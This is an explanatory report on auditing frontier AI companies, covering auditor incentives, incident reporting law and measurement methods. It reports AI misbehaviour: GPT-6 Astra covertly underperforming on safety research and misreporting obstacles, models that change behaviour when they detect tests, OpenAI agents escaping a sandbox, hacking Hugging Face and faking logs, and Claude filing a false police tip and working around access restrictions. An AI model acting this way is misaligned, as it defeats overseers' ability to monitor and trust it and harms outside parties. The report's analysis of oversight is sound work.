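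The average effects were small. When the user appeared to be someone famous in AI rather than an ordinary user, Claude's stated confidence fell by about 1.5 percentage points in each of the first two tasks, and its grades fell by 0.11 points out of 10. Outright refusals hardly changed. A few names had larger effects. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training, Claude's confidence in its decisions fell by 5 points, and it treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. Zhong and colleagues found no evidence that anyone they named had sought this treatment.

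In a test of Askell's name on 24 models from six families, behavioural confidence fell in 22, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in 30 per cent of cases. The latest Claude and GPT models mentioned it in under 3 per cent of cases, but their behaviour still changed. An auditor who relied on reading the reasoning would miss most of these changes.

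The study mostly measured what models said in reply to fixed prompts, not how well they did consequential work. Zhong and colleagues also scaled up the tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot and dropped several that hadn't, including one that asked the model to spot cheating in transcripts. The effect may be weaker where a question has a clear answer. For an auditor, running the same test under several identities and comparing the results is a better precaution than avoiding certain names, because the names with the largest effects differed between models.

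In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported for the UK institute that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Safety work that a model quietly does badly

AI companies now use models for some of their safety work, such as writing tests and repairing monitoring software. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did some of this work worse than other work without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and report obstacles that didn't exist. One project on model sabotage made no progress for days, then advanced quickly after the researcher switched models.

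OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation. One version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the study. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety version and 16 per cent in the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

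The gap was 5 points after excluding outright refusals, and 4.7 after also excluding cases where the reasoning revealed a decision to hold back. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every case where the reasoning included even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI thinks the most likely explanation is excessive caution, since much safety research involves tasks such as training a model to evade monitors. It found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research. Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* treats the finding as far more alarming, because a model that weakens safety work could help pass its own faults on to its successors.

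In some cases Astra dropped samples from a safety evaluation without clearly explaining why. For a compliance auditor, why Astra did this matters less than how it affected the evidence. The log could still record that the evaluation ran on the right model and finished on time, and the company could believe in good faith that it had met its duty. To detect the missing samples, the auditor would have to redo some of the work, or have a different model or a person redo it, and compare the results.

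A random audit needs a large sample to catch a rare breach. In employees' everyday use, Astra's reasoning showed a decision to withhold help silently in 0.25 per cent of safety requests, against 0.11 per cent of capabilities requests. At 0.25 per cent, an auditor would need about 1,200 randomly chosen requests for a 95 per cent chance of including one such case. The true rate of poor work may be higher, since these figures count only the cases where the reasoning revealed the decision. Auditors would make better use of the same hours by checking every one of the few pieces of work that a release decision depends on.

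### Watching ordinary use or designing tests

Auditors disagree about how to deal with models that can detect tests. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, said that auditors can't rely on test environments alone and must find ways to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling ordinary use doesn't reveal new problems before they happen.

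Ordinary use shows what a model does and how often, but only after release and only in situations that have already come up. Designed tests can cover situations nobody has met yet, such as a request for help with a new weapon, and they are the only option when a protocol requires an answer before launch. However, the failure rates they produce are less meaningful. Anthropic warns on its Alignment Science Blog that its own figures are rough because its researchers were deliberately searching for failures.

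The Astra case gives some support to both designed tests and observation of real use. The UK institute found no sabotage of safety research in a designed test before release. OpenAI's staff noticed the underperformance while using the model for real work. But only a designed test with matched pairs could show that the safety framing caused the underperformance.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a way to estimate how often a new model will misbehave. Researchers take real conversations with earlier models, have the new model write the next reply, and count the misbehaviour. After release, they repeat the count on real traffic to check the prediction. OpenAI did this for Astra with 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitor flagged 34 replies as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, an auditor would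 need to read about 4,800 tasks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such reply.

The simulation was realistic but not perfect. A model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. The method partly answers Steinhardt because it can reveal a new model's faults before release, but only in situations that people had already brought to an older model.

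An auditor can also measure how easily a model recognises a designed test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes showing a model one transcript from a test and one from the institute's real coding work, and asking which is the test. If the model answers correctly because the task itself looks suspicious, the test may still be a fair guide, since the task would look just as suspicious in real use. If the surroundings give the test away, such as files that no real project would contain, the auditor should fix them before relying on a clean result.

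## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditors

An auditor with full access can find a breach and still leave it out of the report. In most industries, the company under audit chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm the next year. Auditors therefore have a reason to leave out breaches that no one else is likely to find, because reporting them could lose them the client.

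Suppose Halden's auditor discovers the backdated signature from the autumn release. If the auditor reports it, there is a 50 per cent chance that Halden will switch to another firm and the auditor will lose $3 million in future fees. The expected cost of reporting is therefore $1.5 million. If the auditor stays silent and is found out, it will lose other clients worth $10 million. If the chance of exposure is 5 per cent, the expected cost of silence is only $500,000. If someone re-checked the auditor's work often enough to raise that chance to 20 per cent, the expected cost of silence would rise to $2 million and reporting would be cheaper. Reporting would also be cheaper if Halden could not switch auditors, because the auditor would then lose no fees by reporting.

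Few auditors are likely to make this calculation deliberately. But companies can shop around for a lenient auditor, so lenient auditors may win more business even if each believes it is being fair.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on this conflict comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment there with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

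Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The factories in the experiment hired private auditors, who were supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the regulator. The scheme already had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and get recertified every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors whose reports were inaccurate.

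The scheme worked badly anyway. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the experiment, a proper audit would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

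The experiment covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that were subject to this kind of audit. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
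- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also re-checked a sample of factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the re-checks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Auditors reported 73 per cent of their readings as between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with only 19 per cent of the re-checks. Auditors who invented a reading apparently chose one that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

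The new system cut these false passes by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more violations at the factories under the new one, so the improvement can't be explained just by more honest firms joining the experiment. But some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system still reported 39 per cent of their particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the re-checks.

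The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The reduction came mainly from the dirtiest factories, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The estimate is partly due to a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

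Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they couldn't measure what each part contributed. There is some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped, since the pollution levels they reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when this pay began. But every auditor in the new system started on it at the same time, so something else might have caused the rise. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-checks, for example, a factory could still bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen. If factories still chose their auditors, an auditor would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with re-checks.

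### What carries over to AI

Re-checking should work at least as well in AI as it did in Gujarat. A factory's pollution can change within days, so two accurate readings may differ, and the researchers judged auditors on their average error. But a log entry recording when Halden's biology tests finished should be the same for everyone who reads it. If a second auditor finds that the first misreported it, that single mismatch is strong evidence of a bad audit. Re-checks provide weaker evidence on matters of judgement, such as whether a safety case is convincing.

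Random assignment will be harder for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, because few auditors are qualified. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, and more wanted to join than the researchers needed. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, which would rule out many small firms. If there were three qualified auditors and two had recently worked for Halden, only one would be eligible for the random draw.

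The conflict may also be stronger in AI because there are so few clients. An audit team in Gujarat could take up to 15 factories a year, so it might lose about 7 per cent of its work if one left. An AI auditor with five equally large clients would lose 20 per cent.

Gujarat's regulator also had a record of acting on violations. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the factories had their water or electricity cut off at least once. Better audits gave factories a reason to clean up because the regulator might use the results. AI companies would have less reason to change if nobody acted on their audit results.

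The researchers raised the money for the experiment's central fund themselves, so they did not test whether companies would accept a levy to pay for auditors they could not choose.

Credit ratings offer some evidence from another industry that, like AI, relies on a small number of expert assessors. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang, also in 2011, found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did. Payment was not randomly assigned in either study, but both results fit the pattern in Gujarat.

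### The arrangements on offer

None of the main arrangements for auditing frontier developers in the United States takes the choice of auditor away from the company.

| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who sees the full report | Who may redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois annual audit, from 2028 | The company | The company | The company; the public gets a redacted version | Presumably the company |
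| White House accord | The company | Not specified; presumably the company | The board committee receives the auditor's reports | Not specified |
| External reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic, though its trust can request a review | Anthropic's stated principle is that evaluators should not depend on it financially | Anthropic and the reviewer | Anthropic |
| METR staff embedded at Anthropic | Anthropic | Same principle | Anthropic and METR | Anthropic, within narrow categories |

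Illinois will largely repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, where companies paid their own auditors, but with some extra protections. According to the National Law Review, the developer hires its own auditor, who must have demonstrated expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts. The fee is itself a financial tie, so the rule presumably targets other ties, such as owning the company's shares.

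The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit, and send them to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General. This makes it harder to hide a bad result. But if officials receive only the redacted version, they can judge no better than the public whether the redactions conceal a breach.

The White House accord gives companies more freedom. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the document names no auditors and sets no detailed standards for what they must test. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees an advantage in letting companies choose an auditor without a government licence, because this avoids the usual problems of government-run licensing. It also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break their public promises. But it asks whether a positive audit would protect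 a company from legal action by the government. If so, companies would have even more reason to look for a lenient auditor.

On 3 December 2026, the six signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A committee could therefore complete its review on time without having an auditor's report.

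Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have gone further than the accord requires in some respects. For the 2025 pilot report, the company shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, as management can, but this right does not by itself let the Trust choose the reviewer.

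Federal audit requirements are still only proposals. According to the Cato Institute, some proposals in Congress would, like the accord, have independent verifiers audit companies' risk controls. The FRONTIER Act would ban new state auditing duties, which could prevent a state from later requiring that auditors be centrally assigned or their work re-checked. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would include testing and auditing requirements as well as evaluators based inside companies.

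### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei had proposed these embedded evaluators two months earlier, in September. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) calls on every frontier developer to give a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, whereas METR's earlier reviews mainly judged risk. It would also report incidents and help assess how models are trained. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would adopt the idea too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

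Anthropic announced the first such team on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the design because evaluators may also work for other companies. The team must also keep its work confidential from other METR researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

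Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it did have a veto over METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report earlier in the year. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

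One objection is that evaluators who work beside a company's staff will come to see things as the staff do. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who have a badge and a desk and join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

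The Gujarat experiment showed that better incentives could make auditors more honest, but those auditors spent only about a day at a factory on each of three visits a year. Embedded evaluators see the same people every week, and Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Changing who pays embedded evaluators might therefore not be enough to keep them impartial.

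Defenders can reply that distance also has a drawback, because an evaluator who visits three times a year depends largely on what the company chooses to show. Chiodo himself argues that access to a million documents is useless on its own and that auditors primarily need access to people. One compromise would be to keep a team in the building but replace its members regularly, and have colleagues who have never worked there review its conclusions.

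Critics also worry about redactions. Amodei wrote that Anthropic could remove sensitive information but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks the first proposal gives up too much by reserving any right to redact, and Edwards expects choices about what to redact to be political and commercial. Their concern has some basis. Days before the METR announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

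Under the final terms, Anthropic can require redactions only within narrow categories set in advance, and METR can publicly object without revealing the missing text. This makes it riskier for Anthropic to abuse redactions. But if METR says a redaction hides something important and Anthropic says it protects a trade secret, readers can't tell who is right. Someone independent of both would have to read the passage and decide.

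Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argued they could spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. He pointed out that large banks have rotating teams of resident examiners and processes that have been examined for decades. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement and hoped it would become standard.

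Anthropic makes the comparison with banks and admits that it is imperfect. The most important flaw is that a financial regulator places examiners inside a bank, whereas Anthropic chose METR itself. An evaluator that needs a company to keep inviting it back has some reason to avoid upsetting the company, even with a guaranteed right to publish. A law could remove this incentive by letting a regulator appoint and replace the team.

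### Possible remedies

**Pooled fees** would break the direct financial link between a company and its auditor. Every frontier developer would pay into a fund, perhaps in proportion to its revenue, and the fund would assign and pay the auditors. When Anthropic announced that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, it also said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

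The fund would need to be independent of the companies, since they could otherwise agree on a lenient auditor. It would also have to pay enough for thorough work. The flat fee in Gujarat was nearly twice what factories had been paying, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the audits properly cost some auditors more than the extra money they received.

Until there is such a fund, the share of an auditor's income that comes from a company is a better guide to dependence than whether the company pays it. A $2 million contract would be a tiny part of a global consulting firm's revenue but a fifth of the income of a non-profit with a $10 million budget. However, a large firm may hope to sell the same company other services, which gives it a different reason to be lenient.

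**Rotation** limits how long an auditor can keep a client. It reduces the future fees an auditor could lose by displeasing the client, and brings in someone who might notice what the previous auditor missed. But Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent widespread false reporting, probably because the next factory also wanted a lenient auditor. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation for financial auditors in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it. In AI, changing auditors would also mean losing knowledge of a company's systems, and there may be nobody qualified to take over. Rotating staff within an audit organisation would be easier and would at least make auditors less likely to become friends with the people they audit.

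**Cooling-off periods** address a conflict of interest that can exist even when the company doesn't pay for its own audit. An evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic next year may not want to embarrass it this year. A rule could bar auditors from joining a company for, say, two years after auditing it, and bar former employees from auditing it for two years after they leave. The field is so small that this would exclude some of the people who understand frontier models best, and long bans could discourage researchers from becoming auditors at all. A shorter ban for junior staff and a longer one for those who sign the conclusions might be a reasonable compromise.

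**Accreditation** would stop unqualified firms from selling audits. Illinois requires expertise and the White House accord requires independence, but neither requirement has much effect until someone decides which auditors meet it. An accrediting body would also need an agreed standard, which Krywko notes is still missing. If the standard required years of experience, it could protect the few existing evaluators from competition. Gujarat's auditors were already certified, so certification is of little use unless someone also checks the auditors' work.

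**A body that inspects auditors** would do that checking. After a series of accounting scandals, the United States created one for the auditors of public companies through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit, decides who may perform audits, investigates auditors and sets fines. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so auditors still have a reason to be lenient, though the PCAOB can make leniency riskier.

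A similar body for AI could repeat a random sample of each auditor's checks. But at the 20 per cent rate used in Gujarat, it would miss a single falsified finding four times out of five. Inspectors could instead re-check every finding that a major release depended on and sample the rest.

The inspectors who re-check audits should not compete with the auditors for work. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the re-checks could not audit the factories in the experiment, so they had no clients there to protect. An AI inspectorate would need to be similarly independent of the companies and have access to the same logs and models as the auditors. It should also test the auditors' own security. METR's two security incidents in 2026 became public because METR disclosed them, and a less candid auditor might not have done so.

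## Finding breaches through incident reports, employees and outsiders

An auditor can find breaches only in the systems and records that the audit covers. Other breaches are discovered when a company reports an incident, an employee speaks up or an outsider notices the effects. Finding breaches this way depends on somebody noticing the problem and being willing to report it, rather than on an auditor picking the right record.

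A regulator can use incidents to decide where to look for breaches, although an incident may not involve a breach and many breaches cause no incident. If the law requires a company to report an incident, failing to report it is itself a breach.

### How a reporting duty works

For incident reporting to work, someone at the company has to discover the event, and the company has to decide that it meets the legal definition of a reportable incident. The company then has to tell the designated recipient by a deadline, and the recipient has to act on the report. If any of these steps fails, a regulator may not learn of a serious event.

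California's SB 53 calls the events that developers must report critical safety incidents. There are four kinds:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
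- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

According to Counsel Stack's copy of the act, a developer must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. On the reporting form, the developer gives the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers can amend a report later, so they don't need to understand the cause before they file.

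Illinois will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's standard limit of 15 days. The shorter deadline would help officials warn other companies while an attack is still under way, though the reports would contain less information. Neither deadline helps if the company takes months to discover the incident.

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must review the reports developers send and may review reports from the public, who can use the same online portal, according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office and the Attorney General may pass developers' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the public can't obtain them through a records request. From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary, but its information will be anonymous and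 aggregated, so readers won't be able to use it to judge any one company.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. The models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 AI agents found a message board that other agents had improvised inside OpenAI's systems, and 700 joined the attack.

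Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, stopped it on its own, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with this in its first statement, but also wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity internally. The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the company's alert to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI connected its tests to the attack on 20 July and disclosed its involvement the next day.

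Some people at OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team fixed several weaknesses and OpenAI restarted the tests, but the leaders handling the problem didn't know about the message board. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signals. It also calculated that its current monitoring system, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may perform worse on an unfamiliar one than this estimate suggests.

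The May sighting shows why the word "discovering" in a reporting law can be hard to apply. Suppose a company had to report unauthorized internet access within 15 days of discovering it. If discovery means that any employee has seen the access, OpenAI's report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the attack. But if the 15 days begin only when managers understand what has happened, a company that passes information slowly gets more time to report.

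No reporting deadline applied, because California officials concluded that the incident wasn't reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't intended to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the officials' conclusion to the absence of death, injury or catastrophic harm and to the law's exclusion of safety evaluations.

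The office's position is strong for three of the four kinds of incident, since nobody was hurt and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe. It is weaker for deception because, according to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which is arguably a deceptive way of getting around monitoring. The exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and this one measured hacking. It is less clear whether the episode demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, but OpenAI called it a "warning shot" about losing control of AI, which makes it difficult to argue that the risk was no higher than people had thought. A developer could still reasonably rely on the office's reading, because the office receives the reports.

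The AI Kill Switch Act, a proposed federal law, would have left a similar gap. As *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes it, the Act would make developers report loss-of-control scenarios and models that hide their actions from monitoring, but only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion saves companies from reporting every successful attempt to provoke bad behaviour, but it makes less sense once a model has left the test and entered another company's systems. A better exclusion would cover only what a model does inside the test environment.

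There is also a case for making developers report near misses. Catastrophes are so rare that an office that receives reports only of actual harm will probably get none in most years, and will learn little about how well companies control their models. Requiring a report of every odd action would bury the useful reports and might discourage companies from looking for problems. A manageable compromise would be to require a short confidential report each time a model reaches a real outside system without permission.

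No law required a report, so the public learned the details from OpenAI and from investigators it had invited. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the models' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July. According to Mission Local, they agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The period they examined began a month after the May sighting, so their report couldn't show whether OpenAI should have acted on that sighting.

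### What OpenAI disclosed later

OpenAI reported on 28 July that it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack, though its models had also used exposed login details for a few accounts on other services. More incidents emerged over the following weeks. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found cases where its models went beyond the limits of their tests.

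In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI had known about the posts and chosen not to disclose them, saying they weren't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the wiki posts don't clearly fit either category.

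California's Attorney General later sued OpenAI, alleging that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, the state claims this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found. OpenAI responded that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge.

The figure is weak evidence of how often OpenAI loses control, because the rate depends on how many comparable tests the company ran. Eighty losses would be a rate of 0.8 per cent in 10,000 tests, but 0.008 per cent in a million. The figure also doesn't separate an agent that opened a forbidden website from one that broke into a company. It is better evidence about disclosure, because the state got it through an investigation and not through SB 53's reporting duty.

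On 16 September, OpenAI published a disclosure policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour. The company described its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Any employee can now flag a case, and safety staff decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, with no fixed timetable for complex cases.

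Some of the most serious incidents therefore have no deadline. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that the Hugging Face attack would have gone into the complex category. OpenAI disclosed that attack within a day of recognizing its role, but the new policy would have allowed it to wait months. The company could avoid this problem by publishing a brief notice on a fixed date and adding the explanation later, as California's law already allows.

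### Time to detection and time to report

Measuring both time to detection and time to report helps separate companies that are slow to notice incidents from those that are slow to report them. Time to detection runs from the incident until the company discovers it. Time to report runs from that discovery until the company tells the affected party, an authority or the public.

On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police website, suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic discovered the tip on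 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The police were notified 81 days after the tip. Detection took 72 of those days and reporting took nine, so reporting the incident as soon as it was detected would have cut the delay by only about a tenth. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police had the tip in their records throughout, but it was labeled as spam and never reached detectives. The incident didn't cause the kind of harm SB 53 covers. If it had been reportable, nine days would have met California's 15-day limit but exceeded a 72-hour limit.

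The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged that all the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact. It notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House.

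The table compares the tip with four other incidents. The dates for two of OpenAI's September cases come from Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report.

| Incident | Happened | Company discovered it | Time to detection | Time to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents run code on Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | 1 day |
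| Claude submits the false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days | 9 days |
| An OpenAI model writes instructions to ignore its developer into its own notes | 18 July | 9 August | 22 days | 38 days |
| An OpenAI model uses exposed access keys without permission | 15 May | 25 May | 10 days | 114 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 gets into an outside organisation's systems | January | August | 6 to 8 months | At most 39 days |

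In the Hugging Face case, discovery means the day OpenAI connected the attack to its tests. Using the July alert as the discovery date would shorten the time to detection by a day. If the measure covered the first unauthorized internet access in May, which a team noticed almost immediately, detection would look excellent and reporting very poor. Anyone comparing companies should therefore choose the start and end events in advance.

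Breaches can also go unnoticed until someone looks for them. Anthropic began reviewing its hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and found unauthorized access to real systems dating back to April.

An average time to detection will usually be too low, because it leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet. If an analyst calculates it on 31 October, every September incident in the data took less than two months to find, because any that take longer are still undiscovered. The average for older incidents is more reliable, and analysts should update it when someone finds another old incident.

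### Estimating what nobody reported

If outsiders have two lists of incidents that people compiled separately, they can use the overlap to estimate how many incidents are on neither list. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Consider a hypothetical company that has reported 40 incidents. Outsiders have found 15, of which 10 are also on the company's list. The company therefore reported two-thirds of the incidents that outsiders found. If it reported the same share of all its incidents, its 40 reports are two-thirds of the total, which must be 60. The general formula is:

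N = A × B ÷ M = 40 × 15 ÷ 10 = 60

A and B are the lengths of the two lists, M is the number of incidents on both and N is the estimated total. The lists contain 45 different incidents (40 + 15 − 10), so about 15 were neither reported nor found by outsiders. The estimate is rough because the lists are so short. An overlap of eight would have given an estimate of 75, and an overlap of 12 would have given 50.

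The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't affect an incident's chance of being on the other. This assumption fails when one list adds incidents from the other. Suppose that after the outsiders publish their findings, the company acknowledges four of the five incidents that only the outsiders had listed. Its list grows to 44 and the overlap to 14, so the estimate falls to 44 × 15 ÷ 14, or about 47. The true total hasn't changed, but the company now appears to report nearly everything.

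Reuters, as carried by The Business Times, reported that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the RubyGems software repository, only after third parties had made them public. An analyst should therefore record who found each incident first and leave out entries that the company copied from outsiders or outsiders copied from the company.

The estimate can also be too low because the same incidents are easy for everyone to find. Outsiders can see thousands of posts on a public wiki, but an agent that breaks into a server inside the company leaves nothing for them to see. The company also has less reason to report that incident, since nobody else is likely to expose it. The two-thirds reporting rate would then be too high for hidden incidents. The estimate can instead be too high if an analyst doesn't realize that two entries describe the same event, because missed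 overlaps increase the estimated total.

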